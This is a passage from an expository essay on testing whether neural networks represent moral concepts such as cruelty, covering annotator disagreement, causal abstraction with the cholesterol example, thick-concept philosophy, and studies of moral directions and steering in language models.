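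Becker and colleagues gave 150 passages to three experts, who had worked on the project for more than a year, and two student assistants with a few months of experience. All five had the same detailed instructions. At least four of them agreed on 79% of the passages, and the experts agreed with one another more than the students did. The experts also found moralization more often, in 38% of the passages on average, compared with 23% to 24% for the students. Becker and colleagues explain that the everyday notion of moralization is narrower than the project's definition.

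Experience therefore reduced slips and also changed which concept the annotators applied. This is no problem for "moralization", which the project could define as it liked. But if a manual told annotators to judge cruelty by intent, all ten would soon agree that keeping the hens is not cruel. Their agreement would come from following the manual, and judging cruelty by outcome would be just as defensible as before.

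### Signs of different views

In some disagreements, each side has a recognisable reason. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, discuss a post that objects to men insulting their girlfriends but repeats the insults. Three annotators rated it not offensive and two rated it offensive. Zhang and Çöltekin think some people give more weight to the words and others to what the writer meant.

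They propose an index for such opposition. If P(low), P(mid) and P(high) are the shares of annotators who choose the bottom, middle and top of a rating scale, then

$$\text{opposition}=2\cdot\min\big(P_{\text{low}},P_{\text{high}}\big)\cdot\big(1-P_{\text{mid}}\big)$$

The index is 1 for the hens if five annotators choose the bottom of the scale and five the top, and 0 if all ten choose the middle. The mean rating is the same in both cases. But annotators who choose between the two ends at random can also produce an index of 1, so the index doesn't replace repeated labels.

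Zhang and Çöltekin tried to predict from the text alone how much annotators disagree when they rate offensive, hateful and toxic language. The predicted and actual variance of the ratings had a rank correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.45. For the texts that divided annotators most, with an index near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. One possible reason is that these disagreements depend on the annotators' ideology or experience, which the text does not contain. Zhang and Çöltekin also mention random noise and the small number of such texts as possible reasons.

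*Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of predicting disagreement about the values behind an argument, using labels from four annotators for eight values. For example, one annotator linked a defence of multi-party politics to equal opportunity, while another linked it to achievement and security. Training a separate BERT model for each annotator and comparing the models' predictions gave an F1 score of 0.36, below the 0.51 of random guessing. Training BERT models to predict disagreement directly from the text gave 0.70.

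If stable views caused most of the disagreement, one might expect models of individual annotators to predict it better than a model that predicts disagreement directly. But the comparison gave direct prediction an advantage, because Homayounirad and colleagues could add paraphrases to balance only its training data. A mistake by any of the four annotator models could also create a false disagreement. Ren and colleagues' classifiers did improve when they had separate parameters for each annotator, which supports stable views as an explanation.

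A more direct approach is to compare labels with what annotators value. Zhang and Çöltekin cite work by Maarten Sap and colleagues on how annotators' beliefs and identities influence their labels for toxic language. Chang and colleagues provide psychological and demographic data on each annotator of the Twitter corpus, so researchers can run a similar test for moral themes. But with 23 annotators, a correlation between a personal trait and a labelling habit must exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant.

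### How much each source explains

Chew and colleagues measured several sources of variation in a dataset about logic rather than morality. For each of 500 pairs of sentences, four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

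Chew and colleagues' models imply that a typical annotator departed from the consensus about 18% of the time but later rejected only about 7% of their own labels, so annotators must have stood by many labels that a consensus would count as errors. On items the researchers classed as ambiguous, the odds of departing from the consensus were nine times higher, but the odds of rejecting one's own label were about a third lower. The ninefold increase is partly circular, because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves.

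They also modelled whether each annotator, acting as a judge, accepted each label. The table compares their variance estimates with π²/3 (about 3.29), the fixed variance that a logistic model assigns to everything it leaves unexplained.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's general strictness | 1.16 | 21% |
| The item | 0.94 | 17% |
| The particular pair of labeller and judge | 0.23 | 4% |
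| The labeller | 0.02 | less than 1% |
| Everything else | 3.29 | 58% |

The figures show that stable differences between judges mattered at least as much as the difficulty of the items. This is weaker than Chew and colleagues' conclusion that individual views fit this dataset better than a single shared truth, because the differences are mostly in strictness, and two people with the same conception of cruelty can still differ in how strict they are. The effects of particular pairings of labeller and judge are closer to what rival conceptions would produce, but they account for only 4%, and Chew and colleagues warn that they can also come from shared shortcuts or training. The model has no separate term for a judge's view of one particular item, so that view is included in the remaining 58% together with momentary slips. All the figures for people are also very uncertain because there were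 only four annotators.

We can conclude even less from the published figures for moral labels. Two annotators agree on whether a tweet has any moral content 67% of the time, so a = 0.67, but without a value for r, the stable share could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The gains from annotator-specific classifiers suggest that it is above 0, and the cases that Skorski and Landowska's expert checked suggest that it is below 100%.

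Asking annotators to label the same tweets again would narrow this range at modest cost. If they relabelled 1,000 tweets and gave the same answer to 80%, the stable share would be (0.80 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67), or about 39%, give or take about eight points if a is known exactly. To learn how much of that share comes from different conceptions, the researcher would also have to ask the annotators for their reasons.

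## Does changing a cluster concept have one definite effect?

Annotators may call two acts cruel for different reasons, one because the agent meant to hurt somebody and the other because the victim could not escape. A high-level model with a single variable C gives both acts the value 1 and predicts the same consequences for both. If the network's further outputs depend on the reasons, the effect of a swap that sets C to 1 will vary with the act used as the source.

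In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes explains that an equation in a causal model has to hold regardless of how its variables got their values, whether in the normal course of events or because an experimenter set them. "Set C to 1" is therefore a usable instruction only if it doesn't matter how we carry it out. Spirtes questions whether this is true of personality traits such as extraversion, which may be mixtures of several traits.

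### Total cholesterol

In a hypothetical example from Spirtes and Scheines's *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, researchers conclude from observational data that high cholesterol causes heart disease and recommend low-cholesterol diets. They do not know that one type of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease while another, HDL, prevents it. Diets change the two in different proportions, so experiments with different diets have different results. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, present the example as historical, saying that some experiments found that raising total cholesterol lowered the risk of heart disease and others found that it increased the risk.

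A toy equation shows the problem. Let L and H be the levels of LDL and HDL, and let

$$\text{total}=L+H,\qquad \text{risk}=L-H$$

Raising the total by 10 has no single effect on risk, because the effect depends on how the increase is split between LDL and HDL. If LDL rises by a and HDL by 10 − a, the risk changes by a − (10 − a), or 2a − 10. The change is +10 if only LDL rises, −10 if only HDL rises, and 0 if both rise by 5.

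Spirtes and Scheines call a manipulation ambiguous if the new value of the variable doesn't settle the values of the underlying variables that cause the outcome. In their version of the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 80% if only LDL is high and 10% if only HDL is high. Their figures imply a rate of about 48% in the whole population, so setting total cholesterol to medium can raise or lower the risk.

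They list four possible answers to what this manipulation does. A researcher can give the whole range, average over the underlying combinations using prior probabilities, reply "can't tell", or report a single figure such as 10%. Weighted by population frequencies, the average is about 61%. They consider the single figure misleading, but a randomised trial would produce one, and its results would not show that another diet might have had a different effect.

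Whether the manipulation is ambiguous depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, the probability of heart disease is 30% whenever the total is medium, whichever type is high. Setting the total then has a definite effect on heart disease. But it still has no definite effect on another disease, which depends on HDL alone and has a probability of 20% if HDL is low and 90% if it is high.

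### Two features out of three

Cruelty may be a variable of this kind if it is a cluster concept. Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* contains the best-known discussion of such concepts. He looks for something that all games have in common and finds only overlapping similarities, like those between members of a family. He compares the concept to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres even though no single fibre runs its whole length.

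The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis tested this idea in the 1970s by asking people to list the features of items in categories such as furniture. The items that shared the most features with other members of their category were also the ones people judged most typical. A chair, for example, is more typical furniture than a telephone.

If a concept requires at least k of n listed features, any two cases of it share at least 2k − n of them. Requiring at least three of the five features of bullying mentioned earlier allows 16 combinations, and two cases may share only one feature. If k is half of n or less, two cases may share none of the listed features.

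Suppose cruelty requires at least two of three features: intent to hurt, severe suffering and a helpless victim. Suppose also that a network rates blame from 0 to 10 by adding arbitrary weights of 6 for intent, 3 for suffering and 1 for helplessness.

| Act | Intent | Suffering | Helpless | C | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torturing a cat for fun | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Breaking a rival's jaw on purpose in an even fight | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
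| Mocking a patient in a coma, who notices nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Keeping hens in battery cages while wishing them well | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A taunt its target never hears | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Badly injuring another player by accident | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Waking a baby by accident | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Watering a neighbour's plants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the four acts used so far, this rule happens to give the same values of C as the outcome conception.

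Suppose one subspace carries all three features, and the network computes both cruelty and blame from them. If the question in the base is "Is this cruel?", every swap of that subspace has the effect that C predicts, and IIA is 100%. If the question is how much blame the agent deserves, C is no longer enough to predict a swap's effect. For example, when the base is the unheard taunt, which has a blame rating of 6, swaps from the cat and from the hens both raise C from 0 to 1, but the swap from the cat raises blame to 10 and the swap from the hens lowers it to 4.

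Such reversals are rare here. Blame falls in only one of the 16 pairs with a base that is not cruel and a source that is. A more common problem is imprecise predictions. If all eight combinations are equally frequent as sources, the best single prediction for each value of C misses the network's blame rating by 2 points on average. A model that ignores C and always predicts 5 misses by 3 points on average, so knowing C reduces the error by only a third.

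Typical examples can hide this. If nearly every cruel act in a test set resembles the torture of the cat, nearly every swap with C = 1 leads to a blame rating of 10, and cruelty seems to have a definite effect. If only 2% of the cruel sources lack intent, a researcher who draws cruel sources at random needs 149 swaps for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the four cruel combinations are instead equally likely, 11 swaps are enough.

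*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* proposes a causal abstraction error that uses this. To compute one version, a researcher chooses a value for the high-level variable and then samples a low-level state from all those that correspond to it, including states that ordinary inputs rarely or never produce. In a network, this carries the risk mentioned at the start, that an artificial state may lead to behaviour no input would cause. The researcher can reduce that risk by writing new acts with the rare combinations and using them as sources.

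### When a summary is exact

Rubenstein and colleagues define what it takes for a simple causal model to summarise a detailed one without conflict. As before, τ translates states and ω translates interventions. The simple model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

$$\tau\big(P_X^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big)=P_Y^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}$$

The left side is the distribution we get by intervening in the detailed model X and then translating the outcome. The right side is the distribution we get by translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the simple model Y.

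Total cholesterol fails this condition. If L = 100 and H = 50, we can raise the total from 150 to 160 by setting L to 110, which gives a risk of 60, or by setting H to 60, which gives a risk of 40. Both interventions translate into "set the total to 160", and the simple model has only one distribution of risk for that intervention, so it can't match both outcomes.

Restricting the interventions can make the simple model exact. For example, if HDL always stays at 50, risk equals the total minus 100. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that their own examples also depend on which interventions they allow, and that allowing more would make the transformations inexact.

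They also require ω to respect combinations of interventions, so if we can add one intervention to another in the detailed model, we must be able to add the corresponding ones in the simple model. This could fail for cruelty. Suppose every act in a test set causes severe suffering to somebody who can fight back, so that C depends only on intent. Fixing intent at 1 then sets C to 1. If we also fix suffering at 0, only one feature is left and C becomes 0. The two changes to the features are compatible, but C can't be 1 and 0 at once. A researcher can avoid this by always setting all three features together, as a swap of the whole subspace does.

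For linear models, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that an average can replace its components if each component has the same total effect on the outputs. The components of total cholesterol have effects of +1 and −1, so the theorem doesn't apply. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) states the general idea informally, allowing low-level variables to form one cluster only if they "work the same way" under the allowed interventions. The three features of cruelty don't work the same way, since they add 6, 3 and 1 points of blame. If each added the same amount, the number of features would be enough to predict blame. But C would still be too coarse, because it gives acts with two features and acts with three the same value.

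Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, call the corresponding requirement the abstract invariance condition: two detailed states may share a high-level value only if they have the same downstream effects. This extends the requirement for a value merge to states made up of several variables. They note that people who use an abstraction generally assume the condition holds but can rarely check it, because they don't know the true model. Researchers can check it for any pair of states in a neural network, because they can run the network on both.

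### An error that depends on the diet

In *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, Rischel and Weichwald (2021) replace the demanding standard of exactness with a measure of error. They require the researcher to specify an intervention kernel, which gives, for each value of a high-level variable, a probability distribution over the ways to produce that value. For total cholesterol, the kernel would specify which diets the experimenters use and how often. For each high-level intervention, they measure the distance between the distribution that the high-level model predicts and the one we get by drawing a low-level intervention from the kernel, carrying it out and translating the result. The error is the largest of these distances, which can range from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap.

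We can calculate this using the probabilities from Spirtes and Scheines. Suppose the high-level model predicts a 61% risk of heart disease when the total is medium, which is the average risk among people who naturally have a medium total.

| How the experimenters make the total medium | Actual risk | Error of the model |
|---|---|---|
| In the same proportions as in the population | 61% | 0 |
| Always with high LDL and low HDL | 80% | 0.18 |
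| Always with low LDL and high HDL | 10% | 0.47 |

All three rows use the same detailed model and the same high-level model, so the differences in error come entirely from how the experimenters intervene.

Rischel and Weichwald expect a large error if the ways of carrying out a high-level intervention have substantially different effects. But the error in the top row is 0, even though every individual has a risk of either 80% or 10%, because the high-level model predicts probabilities, which match the average risk. The researcher therefore has to report the spread of effects as well as the error.

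When a model is simplified in two steps, the combined error under this measure can't exceed the sum of the errors from each step. In one of the paper's examples, a room has two air conditioners, and a researcher removes the influence of first one and then the other from a causal model of the temperature. Measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same kind of measure as the KL term used earlier, the two steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the combined error is 1.52. Under the paper's own measure, the errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37. This would help a researcher who first simplifies a network to the three features and then simplifies those to C, because testing each step separately would give an upper limit on the total error.

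### Putting the lost detail into a random variable

Xia and Bareinboim keep the coarse variable and treat the missing detail as random. In their example, claims succeed with probability 0.9 under insurance plans 1 and 3 and 0.1 under plan 2. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap and plan 3 is expensive. Recording only "cheap" or "expensive" violates the abstract invariance condition, because "cheap" covers two plans with very different chances of a successful claim.

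Their solution, a projected abstraction, adds a hidden random variable that determines which cheap plan a customer gets, with probabilities that depend on the company. Four out of five cheap plans from the more reputable company are plan 1, so setting the plan to "cheap" for its customers gives a success rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The other company has the reverse proportions, so its rate is 0.26. The high-level model now needs an arrow from the company to the success of the claim, although in the detailed model the company affects success only through the plan.

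A model of cruelty might need a similar arrow. Suppose that in stories about farms, four out of five cruel acts resemble the battery cages and have a blame rating of 4, while the rest resemble the torture of the cat and have a rating of 10. In stories about schools, the proportions are reversed. Setting C to 1 then gives an average blame of 5.2 for farms and 8.8 for schools, so the model needs an arrow from where the story takes place to blame.

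Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way gives the right probabilities for every question expressed in its high-level variables. But these probabilities are right only for the chosen mixture, and Xia and Bareinboim acknowledge that other choices are possible. The average is also a poor prediction for any particular swap. In the farm example, each source produces a rating of either 4 or 10, so no swap would produce the average of 5.2.

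Natural proportions can also be misleading if setting an aggregate only means waiting until its components happen to have suitable values. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) points out that an outside influence on both the components and the outcome could then look like an effect of the aggregate. Suppose stories about cruel acts mention the police more often than other stories do, and the network assigns more blame whenever the police are mentioned. A comparison of ordinary stories will then suggest that cruelty increases blame, even if the network ignores cruelty. A swap into an unrelated base avoids this mistake, provided that the subspace doesn't also carry the mention of the police.

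### Features, a fixed route or a range

The simplest way to restore definite predictions is to drop C and use the three features directly. The high-level model then predicts every blame rating in the table exactly, but it has no variable for cruelty. The features may also need splitting, because severe suffering could be pain or humiliation, and the network might treat these differently.

A researcher can use effects to decide how finely to divide a concept. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups detailed states into causal classes, whose members all have the same effect on a given outcome, and treats the classes as values of a high-level variable. In the example, all eight combinations of features have different blame ratings, so grouping by exact blame still leaves eight classes. But suppose the network only has to answer whether an act is cruel and whether it deserves more than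 5 points of blame. The second answer depends on intent alone, so four classes are enough. They keep the concept of cruelty but divide it by intent: cruel with intent, cruel without intent, not cruel with intent, and not cruel without intent.

Sometimes a better aggregate is available. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) shows how to weight a sum over many points in time so that an intervention's effect depends only on the value of the sum, not on how the intervention distributes the changes. For cholesterol, the corresponding choice is L − H instead of L + H. For the three features, it is a sum with weights 6, 3 and 1. But that sum is just the network's blame rating, so using it to explain the rating would be circular.

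Another option is to keep C and specify how it changes. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, ask which policies that influence gross national product should count as interventions on it. They propose that researchers first declare a set of elementary actions and then define causal relations in terms of them. For instance, a researcher could declare that making an act cruel means adding intent to an act that has exactly one of the other two features. That action always raises blame by 6 points. If the declared action adds suffering instead, blame rises by 3, and if it makes the victim helpless, blame rises by 1. Each figure is definite, but it is the effect of adding one feature, so calling it the effect of cruelty would be misleading.

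Editing the description of an act instead of the network's state raises the same problem, because it changes C through its causes. *Which practical interventions does the do-operator refer to in causal inference?* (2019) argues, using the example of obesity and cancer, that such changes generally have no uniquely defined effect. One researcher may make a story cruel by adding a malicious thought and another by adding an injury. They could get different results from the same network without either making a mistake.

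Finally, a researcher can accept the spread and report it. In the table, cruel acts have blame ratings from 4 to 10 and the others from 0 to 6, with averages of 7.5 and 2.5. This takes the least work, and the result is no more exact than the concept. But a prediction of "between 4 and 10" is hard to refute, and the two ranges overlap.

C is good enough for predicting whether the network will call an act cruel. For other outputs, researchers should first compare sources that have the same value of C but different features. If their effects differ little compared with the difference between C = 0 and C = 1, reporting the spread is enough. If they differ as much as the blame ratings do here, the features explain the network better than C does.

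### Is a list of features already a conception?

Someone who judges cruelty by outcome alone will object that this list is not neutral, because it includes intent and the "two out of three" rule lets intent help to make an act cruel. A list without intent would not be neutral either, because it would favour the outcome conception. Replacing the concept with its features would then only move the dispute from the value of C to the choice of features.

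The list of features commits the researcher to much less than the rule does. The intent conception, the outcome conception and "two out of three" are all rules over the same three features. There are 256 such rules, because each of the eight combinations of features can count as cruel or not. Without choosing a rule in advance, the researcher can swap one feature at a time and measure whether the network's answer changes. If swapping intent never changes the answer to "Is this cruel?", whatever the other features are, the network doesn't use intent for that question, and the defender of the outcome conception is right about this network.

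The measurements have to cover all combinations of features. Under "two out of three", adding intent changes the verdict only if exactly one other feature is present. A researcher who added intent only to the hens, which already have the other two features, would see the network's verdict stay at "cruel" and might conclude that intent is irrelevant. But the blame rating for the hens would rise from 4 to 10.

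The reply has limits. Researchers can't measure the effect of a feature that isn't on their list, such as indifference to suffering. They can look for missing features by comparing acts that have the same combination of listed features. If the network treats two such acts differently, either the list is missing a feature or the network is responding to the wording. People can also dispute the features themselves, since those who agree that suffering matters may disagree about how much a hen suffers. Finally, swapping intent alone requires finding a part of the network that carries only intent, which may be hard if the network stores the description of an act together with its condemnation.

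## Do networks separate description from evaluation?

Some philosophers think that description and condemnation can't be separated in the human concept of cruelty, so they would expect a network to store the two together. Others hold that calling an act cruel describes it as causing suffering and adds that this is bad. Which view is right determines whether swapping C in a network test changes one thing or two, a description and an evaluation.

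### Can anyone take "cruel" apart?

Separabilists hold that a thick concept combines a description with an evaluation, usually a thin one such as "good" or "bad", which describes very little. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, sets out the simplest version for "tactful". For cruelty it has the form

$$x \text{ is cruel} \iff D(x)\ \text{and}\ x \text{ is bad in virtue of } D(x)$$

where D is a description free of evaluation. Without "in virtue of", an act that causes suffering but is bad only because it breaks a promise would count as cruel.

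The best-known objection comes from John McDowell, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* explains it with the word "chaste". Suppose an outsider does not share the sexual morality behind this word and cannot even imagine sharing it. If "chaste" were a description plus approval, the outsider could learn the description and apply the word to new cases exactly as insiders do. McDowell thinks this is impossible. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept", agreed that an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" the point of such a word.

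Margaret Little's examples make the objection plausible for cruelty. Kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, but a painful spinal tap is not. It is hard to say what the first three have in common without using the word "cruel".

Separabilists can accept all this, because the objection works only if the description alone settles when the word applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse "distributively just" roughly as "good because of certain features of how it divides things", without specifying the features. An outsider who knows only that the term applies to distributions can't predict which ones insiders will call just, because that depends on which features insiders consider good, but the description and the evaluation are still separate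 parts of the meaning. Roberts also concludes that McDowell's argument does not refute separability in general.

Inseparabilists still have to explain how one concept can describe and evaluate without having two parts. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare "brutal" and "bad" with "red" and "coloured". Red is a way of being coloured, but it isn't colour plus something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* objects that a surface can't be both red and yellow all over, whereas an act can be both brutal and selfish.

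Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote this supplement, holds that the meaning of words like "cruel" is purely descriptive, and that speakers take the condemnation for granted when they use them. One piece of evidence is that people who reject the morality behind "chaste" avoid the word even when they wouldn't be calling anyone chaste, as in "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?" Speakers can also drop the evaluation, as when someone who enjoyed a carnival complains that it wasn't lewd and hopes that it will be next year.

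Brent Kyle, a separabilist, offers another explanation, which is that asking whether Isolde is chaste treats it as a real possibility. Objectors reject that possibility because they think nothing is good in that way. It also sounds contradictory to say that mocking an insecure person is cruel but that its cruelty doesn't make it bad in any way. *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2020) was the first empirical study of how ordinary speakers judge such combinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that it found the evaluation harder to cancel than something a speaker merely hints at. The evaluation also seems easier to cancel for positive words than for negative ones, so a causal model that suits "generous" may not suit "cruel".

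### Three causal models

Each of these positions suggests a high-level model, though none of the philosophers proposed a test for networks. Suppose a network answers "yes" to three questions about the torture of the cat: "Does the torturer mean the cat to suffer?", "Is this cruel?" and "Is this bad?" The torture is the base, and the source is a harmless scene from a slapstick cartoon, where nobody takes pain seriously.

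Let D be 1 if the agent intends someone to suffer, E be 1 if the act is bad, and V be 1 if the context treats such suffering as bad. The table gives the predicted answers to the three questions, in order, when a swap changes only one part and the network has already computed E.

| Position | High-level model | Only the description swapped | Only the evaluation swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separabilist | "Cruel" needs D = 1 and E = 1; "bad" needs E = 1 | no, no, yes | yes, no, no |
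| Inseparabilist | One variable K settles all three answers | No such swap exists | No such swap exists |
| Väyrynen | "Cruel" needs D = 1; "bad" needs D = 1 and V = 1 | no, no, no | yes, yes, no |

Swapping the evaluation shows whether the word "cruel" depends on it. In the separabilist model, an act is no longer cruel once its evaluation is no longer negative. In Väyrynen's model, the act is still cruel but no longer bad. A separabilist who thinks that the description alone settles when the word applies, which is the view McDowell attacked, would make the same prediction as Väyrynen. Their models differ only when the description is changed, because the evaluation depends on the description in Väyrynen's model but keeps its old value in the separabilist's.

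The inseparabilist prediction is the hardest to confirm. If a researcher can't find a swap that changes only one part, the concept may be indivisible or the search may have missed the right subspace. The network may also record the torturer's intention outside its concept of cruelty. A swap of K would then leave the first answer at "yes" and produce the same three answers as the separabilist's swap of E. Three questions about one word are therefore not enough, and the researcher needs to test several words that share a description or an evaluation.

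### Moral, grammatical and economic good

A network that separates evaluation from description might apply the same evaluation to very different things. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models distinguish three kinds of good: good deeds, good grammar and high prices.

The first test set has 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue, each in four versions with more and more grammatical errors. The second set has 68 sentences that describe the same actions but add an irrelevant object at one of four prices. For example, the kidney donor notices either a $25 Casio or a $7,500 Omega on the nurse's wrist. Human ratings of morality and grammar had a correlation of only 0.05 across the first set, so a model that distinguishes the two should also give them nearly unrelated ratings.

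Many models did not separate description from evaluation. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult". It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water with "my retirement saving", even though that phrase contains a grammatical mistake. The table shows how ratings from five models correlated with human ratings and with prices.

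| Model | Grammar ratings with human morality | Grammar ratings with human grammar | Price ratings with human morality | Price ratings with actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

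The influence went only one way, since moral ratings in these five models hardly varied with grammar or price. They also correlated with human moral ratings at 0.91 or more. The large closed models did not show this influence. Rare wording does not seem to explain the effect. When Cho and colleagues selected sentences that were equally predictable to Qwen2.5 7B at every level of grammar, the model's moral and grammatical ratings still correlated at 0.40.

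Cho and colleagues computed a direction in the models' internal states for each kind of good. For moral good, they took the average internal state for 48 sentences about good actions and subtracted the average for 48 sentences about bad ones. They did the same with grammatically correct and incorrect sentences, and with expensive and cheap objects. They then measured each test sentence's position along each direction. In one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the moral and grammatical positions had a correlation of 0.75. The moral and economic positions had a correlation of 0.37 in an early layer but −0.80 in a middle one, which is hard to reconcile with a single direction for everything good.

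They then changed the moral direction while the model rated sentences. If v is the direction with length 1 and h is the internal state, the new state is

$$h' = h - k\,(v\cdot h)\,v$$

Setting k = 1 removes the component along v, but this gave no reliable results in the paper's checks, so the experiment used k = 2, which reverses the component. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between moral ratings and human norms fell from 0.92 to 0.68. The correlation between economic ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer, and grammatical ratings also improved in the middle layers. Ratings of unrelated properties, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently.

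Cho and colleagues conclude that moral information had interfered with the other ratings. The changes do support a causal influence, but reversing a component is not the same as removing it. Suppose an economic rating is a times the price plus b times the moral value, plus unrelated noise of size s. If the three parts are uncorrelated and we measure price and moral value on scales with variance 1, the correlation with price is

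$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2+s^2}}$$

Reversing the moral influence changes b to −b but leaves this number the same, so the rise to 0.55 needs another explanation. For example, the reversed component may have cancelled moral information that the model carried along other directions.

The overlap is between different kinds of good, so it doesn't show that description and evaluation are inseparable within "cruel". It is even consistent with their being separable, because donating a kidney and using the right verb form have little in common except that both are good in some way. This would resemble Liga and colleagues' result that the same attention heads serve moral and other norms. But the moral direction may also carry descriptions of help and harm as well as evaluation, because the good actions used to compute it include rescues and the bad ones include mass attacks.

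### Directions for five moral concerns

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied concepts closer to "cruel". They used the five concerns of Moral Foundations Theory, which are also the themes in the agreement figures for Twitter and Reddit. Their test comments came from *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022), whose annotation guide classes language about these concerns as thick and has a separate label for thin moral language.

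The study covered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them base models and half versions trained further to follow instructions. Yu and colleagues expanded a published set of short moral scenarios to about 200 for each concern. For each layer, they took the average state for the concern and subtracted the average for a comparison group, which contained either the other concerns or breaches of mere social convention.

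They tested the directions on Reddit comments that people had already labelled. In the seven base models, each of the five directions separated comments about its concern from comparison texts, though sometimes only weakly. One of their measures is the probability that a text about the concern lies further along the direction than a comparison text. The lowest reported value is just above 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

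Sparse autoencoders gave a more detailed picture. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent each internal state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a very large collection. Yu and colleagues picked the ten features most similar to each moral direction and examined the web texts that activated them most. In one Llama model, the features for care included separate groups for physical suffering and emotional distress. These groups distinguish types of harm, but they don't separate descriptions of harm from condemnation of it.

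To test whether the directions affect behaviour, Yu and colleagues added them to the models' internal states in varying amounts, a method called steering, and measured the models' answers to a questionnaire about the five concerns. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, the score for that concern rose almost linearly with the amount added. In four models, they also tried adding only the ten features, which had a larger effect than the whole direction in 17 of 20 combinations. Steering also shifted answers about political views, with loyalty, authority and sanctity linked to conservatism, as in earlier research on people.

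Yu and colleagues describe the moral concerns as separable, but only from one another. A direction for care could represent suffering, the judgment that suffering is bad, or both. Adding it could raise the score for care in all three cases, so a higher score would not show which it represents. An easy first check would use the thin labels in the Reddit corpus. A researcher could compute a direction from comments that only call something right or wrong and measure how much of the care direction it accounts for.

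Steering is also weaker evidence than a matched swap. For one direction v of length 1, the two interventions on a base state are

$$\text{steering: } h_b+\alpha v \qquad\qquad \text{swap: } h_b+(v\cdot h_s-v\cdot h_b)\,v$$

In a swap, the source determines how far the state moves, and the high-level model predicts a particular answer. In steering, the experimenter chooses α and usually predicts only that a score will rise. Any direction that makes a model agree more with statements about care would pass the steering test, even if the model doesn't use it to classify acts as caring or cruel.

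### Frugal, stingy, generous, wasteful

Neither study kept the description fixed while changing the evaluation. Words about money allow a researcher to do this:

| | Narrator approves | Narrator disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Anna spends little | frugal | stingy |
| Anna spends freely | generous | wasteful |

Cells in the same row have the same facts but opposite evaluations, and cells in the same column have the same evaluation but opposite facts. The researcher writes short texts for each cell without using any of the four words, then asks the network which word the narrator would choose. The texts should also leave open who goes without, because a frugal person often spends less on herself and a stingy person often spends less on others.

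Suppose the researcher swaps only the part of the network that may encode spending. If the base text is "frugal" and the source text is "wasteful", the separabilist model predicts "generous", which fits neither text. With one text for each combination of spending and evaluation, there are 16 pairs, and a network that follows this model gets them all right. If the swap moves the whole concept, the network gives the source's word, which is correct only when both texts have the same evaluation, so it scores 50%. It also scores 50% if the swap has no effect. In the four pairs that differ in both spending and evaluation, the separabilist network scores 100%, while a network scores 0% if the swap moves the whole concept or has no effect.

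A failure to split words like "frugal" and "stingy" into description and evaluation would be more informative if the same method worked on words that certainly have two parts. "Aunt", "uncle", "niece" and "nephew" combine sex with generation in the same pattern. If the researcher can turn "aunt" into "uncle" by changing only sex but can't turn "frugal" into "stingy" by changing only the evaluation, the search method is less likely to be the reason for the failure.

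A researcher can compare separabilism with Väyrynen's view by asking the network "Is Anna frugal?" after the evaluation changes from approval to disapproval. The separabilist model predicts "no", while Väyrynen's predicts "yes" because Anna still spends little. Asking which word fits better would not distinguish the two views, since both allow the network to choose "stingy".

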